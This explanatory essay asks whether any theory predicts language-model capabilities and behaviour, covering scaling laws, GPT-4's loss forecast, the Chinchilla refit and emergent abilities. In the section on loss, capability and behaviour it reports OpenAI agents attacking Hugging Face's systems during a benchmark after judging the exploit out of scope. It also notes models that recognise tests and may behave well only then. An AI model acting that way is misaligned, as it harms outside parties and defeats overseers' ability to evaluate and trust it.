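# Whether any theory predicts what AI systems can do and choose, and whether people could understand one

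## What a predictive theory of AI would have to predict

A predictive theory of artificial intelligence would let a person work out what an AI system will do before anyone tests it, knowing only how its makers build and train it. Engineers have theories of roughly this kind for bridges, aircraft wings and electronic circuits. No accepted theory does this for large language models, which produce text by predicting how a passage continues and are used in chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers find out what a new model can do largely by training it and then testing it. Some researchers also doubt that people could understand such a theory for systems far more capable than today's, even if a person or machine found one.

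### How a language model comes about

A language model is a neural network, a long series of simple arithmetic operations whose results depend on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. The network takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words in numerical form. It multiplies these numbers by weights, adds the products and passes the sums through simple nonlinear functions, then repeats these steps through many layers. It outputs a probability for every token that might come next. To write a sentence, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

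At the start the weights are random and the output is gibberish. Developers then feed the network an enormous body of text and, at each position, compare its probabilities with the token that in fact came next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right token. A probability of 0.25 costs 1.39, a probability of 0.9 costs about 0.11, and certainty costs nothing. The average penalty over the text is the training loss, and training consists of changing the weights so that it falls. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, give the basic rule in one line:

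θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t))

Here θ(t) stands for all the weights at step t, and L for the loss. The gradient, ∇L, lists how steeply the loss rises as each weight rises, and the learning rate, η, is a small number that sets the size of the step. Suppose a network had a single weight w and its loss were (w − 3)². At w = 0 the slope is −6, so with η at 0.1 the next value of w is 0.6. The one after that is 1.08, and w continues to approach 3, where the loss is zero. Training a large model adjusts billions of weights this way at once, and the slope for each weight depends on the current values of the others.

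This initial training produces a network that continues text plausibly but does not reliably do what a user asks, so developers train it further. In fine-tuning, they use a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good answers to requests. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a person or program scores the attempts, and the update makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent progress to such "post-training" techniques, including letting a model use more computing power on each answer, although using more for initial training still brings gains. A theory that covered only the initial training would miss much of what shapes the finished system.

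### Why the recipe does not give the result

Researchers can inspect every ingredient of this process. Simon and colleagues list four: the network's architecture, the data, the task that the loss measures, and the learning rule together with its random starting values and settings. A researcher can also record every weight and gradient at every step. "Nothing about the learning process is hidden," they write, and few sciences have such complete access to what they study. They see complexity as the obstacle. Huge numbers of weights interact nonlinearly, small choices of settings matter in subtle ways, and nobody has found a simple description of the data, even though anyone with access can read each training example.

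So in one sense the recipe does determine the outcome, because anyone who carries out all the updates will arrive at the final weights. But carrying out all the updates is training the model, so this method gives the answer only once the model already exists. A predictive theory would need a shorter way to work out the outcome, which we don't yet have.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, compares making AI systems to gardening. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), he borrows a phrase from his co-founder Chris Olah, writing that these systems are "grown more than they are built". A gardener picks the species, water, light and trellis, which determine roughly where the plant grows but not its exact shape. Similarly, a model's makers pick the architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, but its internal mechanisms form on their own.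 Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, used the same image when he spoke to VandeHei and Allen (2026) for *Behind the Curtain*, a column for the news site Axios. The two journalists add that laboratories learn how a model behaves much as one would test a person, by giving it a task and watching.

Having the finished weights does not help much either, because they aren't labeled with what they represent. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, did his graduate work on an older kind of AI whose parts were labeled: Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of probable causes and effects. One node might stand for influenza and another for fever, with an arrow between them and a probability for the link. In Masters of Scale's *Flourishing in the age of AI*, he recalls that back then "we kind of understood everything about what we were doing", and says that he and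 many colleagues are surprised by the power of deep neural networks.

### Loss, capability and behaviour

"What will the model do?" runs together several questions, and success with one of them can pass for success with another.

The loss is the easiest target because it is an average over a vast amount of text, and averages of that size tend to move smoothly. But they can hide large differences in ability. Suppose one token in ten thousand is a digit that only correct arithmetic can supply. A model that guesses at random among the ten digits has a loss of 2.3 on those tokens, and a model that has mastered arithmetic has a loss of zero. That difference shifts the average loss by only 0.00023, so someone could forecast the loss to three decimal places without knowing whether the model can add.

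A model's capability is what it can do when someone asks it to, such as solve an equation, repair a program or explain a step in a chemical synthesis. Developers measure capability with tests. Besides the model's weights, the score depends on how the tester phrases the request, which tools the model has and how much computing power it may use to answer. A forecast of capability has to state these conditions to be specific.

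Behaviour is what a model does when it could do several things. In July 2026 OpenAI gave a group of AI agents (models that act on computers over many steps) a benchmark to solve, and the agents attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. VandeHei and Allen quote one agent's written reasoning, which classed the exploit as outside the intended scope, noted that its peers were doing it, and concluded that they should continue. With a perfect forecast of capability, OpenAI would have known that its agents could break in, but not whether they would do so unasked and against a limit they had recognised.

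Behaviour is also harder to check than capability. A model that scores badly on a mathematics test is usually bad at the mathematics, but a model that behaves well on a test of conduct may only have recognised that it is being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real use. Amodei says that trying to detect a model's deceit through conversation is like asking a suspected terrorist whether he is one. The answers provide some evidence, but not enough to rely on.

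### Prediction with and without a reason

People can forecast any of these things in different ways. In trend extrapolation, a developer trains a series of small models, plots their results against size or computing power, fits a curve and extends it to a model that does not exist yet. The best-known curves of this type are the scaling laws for loss. With a statistical predictor, a researcher records which questions a set of models got right, fits a formula that links features of the question and the model to the chance of a correct answer, and applies it to new questions. Motor insurers similarly price policies for young drivers well without knowing why any one driver will crash. A full predictive theory would derive the outcome from the recipe, without needing earlier models or test results.

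The classic example of the difference comes from astronomy. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler used Tycho Brahe's observations to find that the square of a planet's period is proportional to the cube of its average distance from the sun. With periods in years and distances in multiples of the earth's own, T² = a³. The rule was a very good fit to six planets. It also worked for Uranus, which William Herschel discovered in 1781. Uranus is 19.2 times as far from the sun as the earth is, and Kepler's formula correctly gives it a period of 84 years, but the formula doesn't explain why period and distance are related in this way.

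Isaac Newton supplied one in 1687. He assumed that the sun attracts a planet with a force that weakens as the square of the distance, and that force equals mass times acceleration. For a circular orbit of radius r the derivation takes two lines. The sun's pull produces an acceleration of GM/r², where M is the sun's mass and G a constant of nature. A body that goes round a circle in time T has an acceleration of 4π²r/T². Setting the two equal gives

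T² = (4π²/GM) r³

which is Kepler's rule, now with its constant explained. The planet's own mass has dropped out, and that is why one constant serves for all the planets. The sun's mass has stayed in, and so the moons of Jupiter must obey the same rule with a different constant. The derivation also shows where the rule should fail, namely where other bodies pull hard enough to matter. In the nineteenth century Uranus did stray from its expected path. Kepler's formula could register only a misfit, whereas Urbain Le Verrier used Newton's theory to calculate where an unseen planet would have to be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to the spot.

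An accurate forecast doesn't prove that anyone understands the thing forecast, and people can also understand how something works without being able to predict its details. Amodei mentions snowflakes, economies and the development of the brain as things that people understand at the level of principles but not in detail. Meteorologists, for example, can't predict the shape of a particular snowflake. In a table of parallels with physics, Simon and colleagues put neural scaling laws in the same row as the laws of Kepler, Boyle and Ohm, which seems the right place for them. Newton later derived Kepler's laws from more general principles, which gives some reason to hope that scaling laws can be derived too, but their regularity doesn't guarantee it.

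### The claim that no theory predicts today's systems

The strongest form of the claim is that nobody can use the recipe for a large model, or even its finished weights, to derive what it will do in a situation nobody has tried. On this view, every successful forecast so far has relied on a trend or on tests.

*A Moment in Time for AI* (Horvitz, 2024) describes capabilities as emerging faster than the understanding of their underlying principles. Amodei makes a stronger claim, which carries some weight because he sells such systems. He writes that because developers do not understand their models' internal mechanisms, they "cannot meaningfully predict" harmful behaviours that nobody intended, and so they struggle to rule them out. His complaint is about behaviour and mechanism, so it is compatible with excellent forecasts of loss. He does think this ignorance can be overcome, and would "bet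 strongly" on a reliable "MRI for AI", a way to examine a model's insides and diagnose its faults, within five to ten years. Such a scan would be a great advance, but it would need an existing model to examine, and a predictive theory has to make its predictions before the model exists.

In his draft paper *AI and World Models*, Robert Worden (2026), of the Active Inference Institute, gives a flat no to the physicist's question of whether a theory is possible at all. He begins with engineers, who ordinarily have what he calls an input-output theory of their devices. It predicts the output for any given input, and they use tests to confirm it. Ten successful tests are little evidence about thousands of future cases unless they confirm a simple theory that covers those cases too. In his account, a theory deserves belief when it is short compared with the data it accounts for. The safety case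 for a steam locomotive can ignore fields and beaches because a locomotive stays on its rails.

He then imagines a program that multiplies whole numbers by looking up the answers in a gigantic table of unknown origin. The program passes 120 tests, but Worden thinks nobody should trust it with the next pair of numbers, because the only available theory of the program is the table itself, and any entry that nobody has checked may be wrong. People can trust a pocket calculator because they know its method and can prove that the method works for every pair.

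A large neural network, he argues, is like the table. A complete theory of it would be a catalogue of billions of weights, and the only way to predict the network's output for an input would be to run it on exactly that input. A slightly different input might give a completely different output. Further training adds to the problem, since the theory must then cover the post-training too. He concludes that a network which passes a test "has only passed that test case, and nothing more".

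Testing can put a limit on a network's failure rate without a theory of the network. If a tester draws 1,000 cases at random from those that users will in fact bring, and the network fails none of them, the true failure rate is very probably below 0.3 per cent. But the tester cannot extend this result to cases unlike the sample, or to a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test, and these are the cases that matter most for safety.

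The comparison with the table also assumes much of what Worden wants to prove. He stipulates that nothing is known about the table's origin, whereas a trained network comes from a known procedure run on text full of patterns. Even if a complete description of the network takes billions of numbers, a much shorter one may be good enough. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, and Boyle's law relates its pressure to its volume without reference to any individual molecule. Simon and colleagues expect deep learning to have similar regularities beneath its complexity, mainly in coarse averages. Worden could fairly reply that averages don't help someone worried about the one prompt in a million that draws out a dangerous answer. His argument does not show that a theory is impossible, but it does show that a safety engineer would need one to predict much more than the loss.

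### The claim that people could not understand such a theory

If Worden were right, the question of human understanding would hardly arise. He says that no future engineer, and no superintelligence that studied the network, could build a tractable theory of it, because there is none to build. Someone who doubts that people could understand a theory can still accept that a correct theory of far more capable systems may exist, and that a machine may find it and even check it. The strongest version of this doubt is that no trained person could follow the theory and use it to answer new questions without running the system, however long they studied and however well they were taught.

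Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, told CBS News that his early work rested on the hypothesis that a few simple principles, comparable to the laws of physics, could explain intelligence (*"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*). When asked whether the field had reached that goal, he said it had gone beyond expectations and pointed to rapid progress towards intelligent machines, but he did not name the principles.

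General arguments like these will not settle either claim. We can learn more from particular attempts at prediction and explanation, provided we ask the same questions of each. Which results did anyone predict in advance, rather than fit a curve to afterwards? Was the prediction a number with a margin of error, or only "better than last year"? Did it come from a trend, from a statistical fit to test results, or from a theory that derives the result? How much of the reason could a person understand, well enough to say what would happen if the recipe were different?

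## Forecasting GPT-4's training loss from smaller models

The best-known case of a result predicted in advance concerns GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in March 2023. Engineers can tune a small model by training it repeatedly with different settings, but a run as large as GPT-4's costs too much for that, so OpenAI wanted to learn from small runs how the big one would turn out. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company trained a series of smaller models by the same method, none with more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, and fitted a curve to their final losses. The curve has the form

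L(C) = E + K/C^p

where C is the computing power that goes into training and E, K and p are constants that come from the fit. As C grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the loss approaches the floor, E.

OpenAI made its prediction shortly after the GPT-4 run began and used no partial results from it. Strictly speaking, it forecast the loss on the company's own code, which was not in the training data, so GPT-4 could not do well by having memorised it. The report claims "high accuracy" but gives no error figure. It also omits the model's size, its data and the computing power used, so nobody outside the company can redo the calculation.

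An open project has since published the kind of figure that OpenAI left out. The Marin Community's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, which describes one model in the Delphi series, gives the result of a forecast that the team registered beforehand. The team predicted the final loss of a model with 25 billion parameters and 600 billion tokens of training text to within 0.2 per cent, using runs that took 300 times less computing power.

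The accuracy of the forecasts depended a good deal on the choice of formula. *Meta Models* (2026), a paper on predicting the results of training, compares forecasts for the seven Delphi runs that were larger than those used in the fit. The team's own forecast missed by 0.018 on average, while a standard scaling law fitted to the same small runs missed by 0.149.

OpenAI also tried to forecast GPT-4's pass rate on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems, which is closer to a measure of skill than training loss is. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. A larger model sometimes does worse than a smaller one on a single problem, but the logarithm of the pass rate, averaged over many problems, followed an approximate power law in computing power. OpenAI sorted all but the 15 hardest problems into six groups by difficulty and registered its predictions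 before GPT-4's training finished, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. The report calls the predictions for the third-easiest group very accurate and says the others were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

The method uses the logarithm of the pass rate, which is undefined at zero, so OpenAI used only problems that every model in the series would solve at least once in a large number of attempts. The method therefore could not forecast a skill that the small models lacked altogether.

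OpenAI concedes that some capabilities remain hard to predict, such as performance on a task called Hindsight Neglect. In this task, a model must use the odds to judge whether a bet was worth taking, regardless of how it turned out. Among earlier models, the larger ones did worse. GPT-4 reversed that trend, so extrapolating from the earlier models would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

### The formula, with numbers

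OpenAI's curve has only one input, computing power. The more informative version separates the two things that computing power buys, a bigger model and more text:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. It is above zero because nobody can be certain how a sentence will continue. A/N^a is the extra loss from using a finite model, and B/D^b is the extra loss from training on finite text. The exponents a and b determine how fast these two terms shrink as N and D grow.

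Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published this law in 2022, after training more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. They used their findings to design a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 20 tokens of text per parameter, or 1.4 trillion tokens. Two years later Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce the fit. They did not have the original data, so they recovered 245 of the runs from a published chart, reading each model's size and computing power from the position of its dot and its loss from the dot's colour. They set aside five outliers and fitted the same formula to the rest. Their constants were

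L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

whereas the original ones were

L(N, D) = 1.6934 + 406.4/N^0.3392 + 410.7/D^0.2849

Putting Chinchilla's own size and data into both formulas gives the following, rounded to three decimals.

| | Corrected fit | Original fit |
|---|---|---|
| Floor, E | 1.817 | 1.693 |
| Penalty for finite size | 0.081 | 0.085 |
| Penalty for finite text | 0.075 | 0.142 |
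| Predicted loss | 1.974 | 1.921 |
| Saving from twice the parameters | 0.017 | 0.018 |
| Saving from twice the text | 0.017 | 0.025 |

Doubling the parameters to 140 billion roughly doubles the cost of training but, on the corrected fit, lowers the loss by less than one per cent, from 1.974 to 1.956. The typical (geometric mean) probability that the model assigns to the right next token rises from 13.9 to 14.1 per cent. The gain is small because most of the loss is a floor that no amount of spending can lower, and the rest shrinks slowly.

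The two fits agree on the value of extra parameters but not on the value of extra text. With the corrected constants, doubling either lowers the loss by about the same amount, so Chinchilla's split between parameters and text was well balanced. The original constants make text look more valuable and imply that a developer should use about 70 tokens per parameter. That contradicted Hoffmann's other two methods, which gave about 20, as the corrected fit does.

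This happened because Hoffmann's team averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, and the smaller numbers led the fitting program to stop too early. Rounding in the published paper made the problem worse. The same mistake produced error margins so narrow that the replicators estimated they would have required about 600,000 training runs. One of the lead authors confirmed the mistake.

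### Why this is an empirical law

The formula doesn't explain why a should be 0.35 rather than 0.5. Researchers obtain the exponents by training models and fitting a curve, much as Kepler obtained his rule from Tycho's tables, and the exponents depend on how they fit it. Jared Kaplan and colleagues set out the first widely used laws for language models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They found that loss falls as computing power rises, with an exponent of about 0.05, using a curve with no floor term. The survey in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) gives an exponent of about 0.154 for the part of the loss above the floor, when the curve includes a floor and the split between model size and text is the best one.

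That difference can make a forecast much less accurate. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fits both kinds of curve to the five smallest models in Pythia, an open family of models, and uses them to predict the loss of the three largest. The curve without a floor predicted a loss 0.50 too low for the 12-billion-parameter model, an error nearly thirty times the reduction in loss from doubling Chinchilla's parameters. Adding a floor reduced the average error from 22 per cent to 6 per cent on one version of the training text, and to 10 per cent on another.

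The advice developers drew from these laws has also changed. Kaplan's team concluded that the best model size grows in proportion to computing power raised to the 0.71, so a developer with ten times the computing power should make the model about five times larger and use only twice as much text. Hoffmann's team found that both should roughly triple. Kaplan's team also identified a point, far beyond the models they studied, where two of their own equations contradict each other, and warned that their predictions should fail before then.

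The form of the equation is not settled either. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula in which the effects of model size and the amount of training text interact, whereas Hoffmann's adds them. In a test on 112 high-compute runs, with every formula fitted only to runs that used less compute, the new formula had an average error of 0.6 per cent, just over a quarter of the additive law's. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) points out that a forecast becomes less certain the further it reaches beyond the pilot runs, and that a change in the data or the training method can change the curve itself. OpenAI and the Marin team both kept their recipe constant as they scaled up, but a developer who changes it partway can't assume that the fitted curve still holds, or use it to predict how much the change will matter.

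### Deriving an exponent from the statistics of language

A theory could do better by calculating the exponent from something other than the losses of a series of models. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues claim to have done this for the first time with real text in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026). Their theory uses two properties of the text and covers the case where the model is large enough that only the amount of text limits its performance.

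One property is how much context helps. A reader who has seen ten words of a sentence can guess the next word better than a reader who has seen two, but each additional word helps less. With n earlier tokens, the uncertainty about the next token exceeds its eventual minimum by an amount that falls roughly as n^(−γ). The other property is how quickly the correlation between tokens weakens with distance. For tokens n places apart, it falls roughly as n^(−β).

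Now suppose that the training text contains P tokens. Chance alone produces spurious correlations in any finite text, of a size around 1/√P. A model can learn to use a token n places back only if the real correlation at that distance stands out from this noise, which requires n^(−β) to exceed P^(−1/2). So the furthest useful distance grows as P^(1/(2β)). Putting this distance into the first relation, n^(−γ), gives

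loss above the floor ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

On this account a model improves with more text mainly because it can make use of words further back.

The team tested the formula on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles. For TinyStories they measured γ as 0.325 and β as 0.88, from which the formula predicts an exponent of 0.185 ± 0.013. When they trained models on increasing amounts of the stories, the measured exponent was between 0.177 and 0.195. For WikiText the prediction was 0.141 ± 0.025, and the measured range was 0.132 to 0.155. With an exponent of 0.185, ten times as much text removes about 35 per cent of the loss above the floor, compared with 28 per cent for an exponent of 0.141.

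These measured ranges come from the first five points of each learning curve. With twelve points, the range for TinyStories drops to between 0.149 and 0.175, which barely reaches the prediction. The team expected this kind of departure once the useful distance approaches the longest passage the model can take in.

Unlike a fitted curve, the theory also lets a trained person work out how different data would change the result. For example, the formula shows that if distant words in a text were more strongly related, so that β was smaller, a model would gain more from each addition to the data. The theory assumes that a network quickly learns to exploit everything within the useful distance. The team confirmed this for their own models but expects it to be false of shallow networks.

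The theory still falls well short of Newton's. Counting words gives β, but γ is impractical to count, so the team estimated it from the losses of a model they had already trained on the same text. They adjusted no free constant to make the slopes agree, but nobody could have computed the prediction without first training a model. The theory gives only one exponent, not the constants A and B, the floor, or the exponent for model size, so it could not have produced OpenAI's forecast. The experiments were also small. Most of the models had about 100 million parameters and could use a few dozen tokens of context, whereas commercial models train on trillions of tokens and can take in more than 100,000 at once.

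A power law on its own is also weak evidence for any particular explanation. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov trained networks to predict random walks on graphs, where a point hops at random between connected nodes. The losses followed power laws nearly as well as they do for language, although such data need not contain the power-law patterns that Cagnetta's team relies on. Better evidence for the team's theory is that it correctly predicted a different slope for each of two kinds of text. Simon and colleagues, whose wider programme for a theory of deep learning is covered in a later section, still count predicting scaling laws among the open problems.

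### What a loss forecast leaves out

Even a perfect forecast of loss does not predict which skills a model will have or what it will choose. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) observes that average loss can fall smoothly while performance improves on some tasks, stalls on others and gets worse on a few.

The forecast also covers only the initial training. This mattered less in 2023, when OpenAI reported that GPT-4's average score on multiple-choice exams was about the same before and after reinforcement learning from people's ratings. Developers now also use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason through mathematics and programming problems. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) argues that such later training weakens the link between the computing power used in initial training and the finished model's performance.

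Reinforcement learning therefore needs curves of its own, and these usually track a score rather than a loss. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) examines two candidates. One, which Khatri and colleagues introduced in 2025, is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of computing power:

R(C) = R₀ + (R_max − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^s)

R₀ is the score before reinforcement learning, and R_max is the ceiling. C_mid is the computing power at which the model has made half the possible gain, and s sets how steep the curve is. Suppose a model starts at 20 per cent with a ceiling of 80 per cent, and s is 1. It scores 32 per cent at a quarter of C_mid, 50 per cent at C_mid and 68 per cent at four times C_mid. The other candidate is a straight line, in which each doubling of computing power adds the same number of points.

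Most developers cannot afford to train long enough to see the S-curve flatten, and before that it is hard to tell apart from a straight line. Both fitted the observed runs almost perfectly. But the straight line must eventually fail on a test scored out of 100 because it has no ceiling, while the early runs reveal little about where the S-curve's ceiling is. The paper reports reliable extrapolation up to twice the computing power for mathematics and average scores, with more variation for coding and planning. That is much less than the factor of 300 for Delphi's loss or 10,000 for GPT-4's, although scores are noisier than losses and the comparison is rough.

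*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) finds that the best model size, batch size and learning rate follow power laws in computing power, but notes that there is little earlier work on the subject. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), models with a lower loss after the initial training solved more problems at the first attempt after a given amount of reinforcement learning, with correlations between −0.93 and −0.99. The correlation was stronger after a lot of reinforcement learning than before any. A forecast of the initial training loss is therefore still somewhat useful for predicting performance after reinforcement learning, at least for models trained with the same recipe and for tasks with answers that a program can check.

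## Skills that appear suddenly as models grow

OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's programming scores covered only problems that its smaller models could sometimes solve. For many other skills, small models' scores seem to provide no trend to extrapolate. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of examples in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. As computing power increases, the test score stays near chance over a long stretch and then climbs steeply.

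One example is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero while training compute grew by several orders of magnitude. The score then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters, a size that took about 2 × 10²² arithmetic operations to train. In Google's LaMDA family, the jump came at 68 billion parameters and 10²³ operations, about five times as much of each. Anyone who used GPT-3's threshold to predict LaMDA's would have guessed much too low. Wei and colleagues warn that the threshold for a skill is not fixed, since better training data, for instance, may lower it.

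Scores that stay flat as models grow can also mislead researchers about why a model fails. In a test called Word in Context, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than guessing. Its developers thought the cause might be its design, because it reads text only from left to right, and they suggested training a model of similar size that reads in both directions. Google later got scores above chance from PaLM, a left-to-right model with 540 billion parameters.

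Some techniques also work only once a model reaches a certain size. Models now routinely write out their reasoning before answering, but on mathematical word problems this beat direct answers only in models trained with about 10²³ operations or more. Tests on smaller models would have given developers no reason to adopt it.

### Whether the scoring rule creates the jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers mark the answers. Loss falls smoothly as models grow, so the probability p that a model gives to the right next token rises smoothly too. But many tests give credit only if every token of the answer is right. If an answer has L tokens, and each is right with probability p independently of the others, then

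probability that the whole answer is right = p^L

For an answer of ten tokens this gives the following.

| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 4 | 0.6% |
| 0.7 | 3 | 2.8% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 10.7% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 34.9% |

The model makes one fewer mistake per answer at each step, but most of the rise in its score, from 0.1 to 35 per cent, comes in the last step. A short test usually hides the early progress, because a model with a 0.1 per cent chance of answering each question correctly has about a 90 per cent chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions.

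Schaeffer's team tested this account on GPT-3 models with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they scored each answer by how many tokens someone would have to add, delete or change to correct it, performance improved smoothly with model size instead of jumping. When they returned to the all-or-nothing rule but used many more questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. Scores also fell with the length of the answer roughly as the formula predicts, although a model's errors on different digits are not really independent.

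The team also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92 per cent of the emergent abilities that Wei had catalogued there appeared under two scoring rules. One was exact match, and the other was a multiple-choice rule that gives full credit if the right option has the highest probability and none otherwise. Networks that classified handwritten characters improved steadily with size, but the team made the skill seem to appear suddenly by giving credit only when every label in a sequence was correct.

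This explains how a score can stay at zero while a model improves. The jump still matters, because someone who wants a sum or a working program needs all of it right. Schaeffer's team also knew the results before rescoring them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) raises the possibility of hindsight bias, since researchers may find a measure that shows smooth progress only after scores on the natural measure have jumped.

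Even a forecaster who has the right measure in advance can be far off, because the formula magnifies small errors in p, the probability of getting each token right. Suppose an answer has 100 tokens and the forecaster expects p to be 0.99. The predicted score is 37 per cent, but if p turns out to be 0.98, the actual score is 13 per cent.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on correct answers improved even among small models that scored close to random. But they could not use the loss to predict how large a model must be before its score rises. They also noted that jumps occur on classification tasks, where a model makes a single choice and partial credit does not apply. Schaeffer's team replied that all-or-nothing scoring can distort results on these tasks too. When they rescored LaMDA on such tasks with the Brier score,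 which adds up the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the correct answer, the jumps disappeared.

Other jumps remain under smoother scoring. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers trained networks to add, using different random starting values, and tested them on sums of unfamiliar length. The results fell into two clusters instead of spreading out around an average. The researchers then replaced exact match with the loss on the worst token in each answer, which changes smoothly with the model's probabilities, to rule out a scoring effect, and the clusters remained. This randomness is a different obstacle to prediction, because a forecaster who knew everything about the recipe except the random starting values could at best give the odds that a network would learn the skill.

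*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, change abruptly at the same point, and interprets this as a real reorganisation of the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how networks work internally, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all of them. It leaves open which changes in performance correspond to changes in a model's internal mechanisms.

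### Why multiple-choice scores resist forecasting

On some multiple-choice tests, changing the scoring rule doesn't remove the jump either. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues tested models at successive stages of training on MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, and C-Eval, a similar Chinese test. Performance began to improve markedly only after the training loss had fallen below a certain level, whether they measured accuracy, the probability of the correct answer or the Brier score. A forecaster could watch for that level, but would need models that have already passed it to find out where it is.

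*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) identifies one reason multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast. The score depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 0.4. It answers correctly if it gives each of three wrong options 0.2, but incorrectly if it gives one of them 0.5, even though the probability of the right option is the same.

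A larger model can even predict the right answer to a multiple-choice question better than a small one and still be marked wrong. The small model might give the right option a probability of 0.02 and each wrong one 0.01, with most of the probability on other text. It is marked right because the right option has the highest probability of those listed. A larger model that has learned what plausible answers look like might give the right option 0.30 and a tempting wrong one 0.35. Its loss on the right answer is much lower, but it is marked wrong.

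The team tested five families of models on twelve benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between the computing power used in training and the raw probability of the right answer, then recalculated it after each step that turns that probability into a score. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, about 90 per cent of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 for the raw probability. That share fell to 40 per cent when the team measured the right option's probability only relative to the other options, and it fell further when they converted the result into right or wrong. Using the Brier score instead did not restore the lost correlation, because that score also depends on the wrong options.

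Averaging over many questions does not solve the problem, because when probability shifts from one wrong option to another, the model can lose a mark on one question without gaining one on another. The team suggests forecasting the probability of every wrong option on every question. They found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together, which gives some hope for such forecasts, but for a given probability of the right option, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. They did not test whether the forecasts would work.

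### How often task scores follow a simple curve

None of this shows how common the difficult cases are. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, tried to find out. A downstream task is a test that researchers give to a trained model, such as answering questions, as distinct from predicting text. Earlier researchers had proposed that a task score y follows a simple function of the loss x:

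y = a·exp(c·x) + b

Here a, b and c are constants fitted to each task. If the formula holds, a developer can plot scores against exp(c·x), draw a straight line through the results of small models and extend it.

Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks from an influential 2024 study by Gadre and others that had used this approach. Only 18 of them, or 39 per cent, followed the expected curve closely. The other 28 departed from it in five ways. On some tasks, scores got worse as the loss improved, and on others they changed direction. Some improved too erratically for a useful fit, and some showed no trend at all. The rest followed an S-shaped curve, with a sudden rise that small models would not have revealed. Many of the 46 are widely used tests, so an odd choice of tasks does not explain the failures.

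Lourie's team arrived at the 39 per cent by classifying each task from the full set of results, including those of the largest models. A forecaster would have only the small models' results, so the figure is not a success rate for forecasts. On the other hand, an S-shaped curve is still regular, and a forecaster with some results from the steep part might be able to extend it.

The team also found that changing the validation data, the text on which researchers measure the loss, could reverse a conclusion. They compared models trained on C4, a collection of web pages, with models trained on RedPajama, a broader collection. On CoQA, a test of questions asked in conversation, the RedPajama models reached good scores sooner, at a higher loss, when the team measured the loss on C4, but the C4 models did so when the team measured it on code in 100 programming languages. On HellaSwag, a test of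 choosing a sensible continuation, the two groups had similar scores at the same loss on C4, but the C4 models looked much better when the team used code.

Both comparisons used the same models and test scores, and only the loss on the horizontal axis differed. A likely explanation is that RedPajama contains a lot of program code and C4 very little. Models trained on RedPajama therefore have a low loss on code, but this does little to help them understand an English conversation. So when a RedPajama model and a C4 model have the same loss on code, the C4 model will tend to be better at English. A developer who used such a chart to choose training data could pick the wrong data because of the text used to measure the loss.

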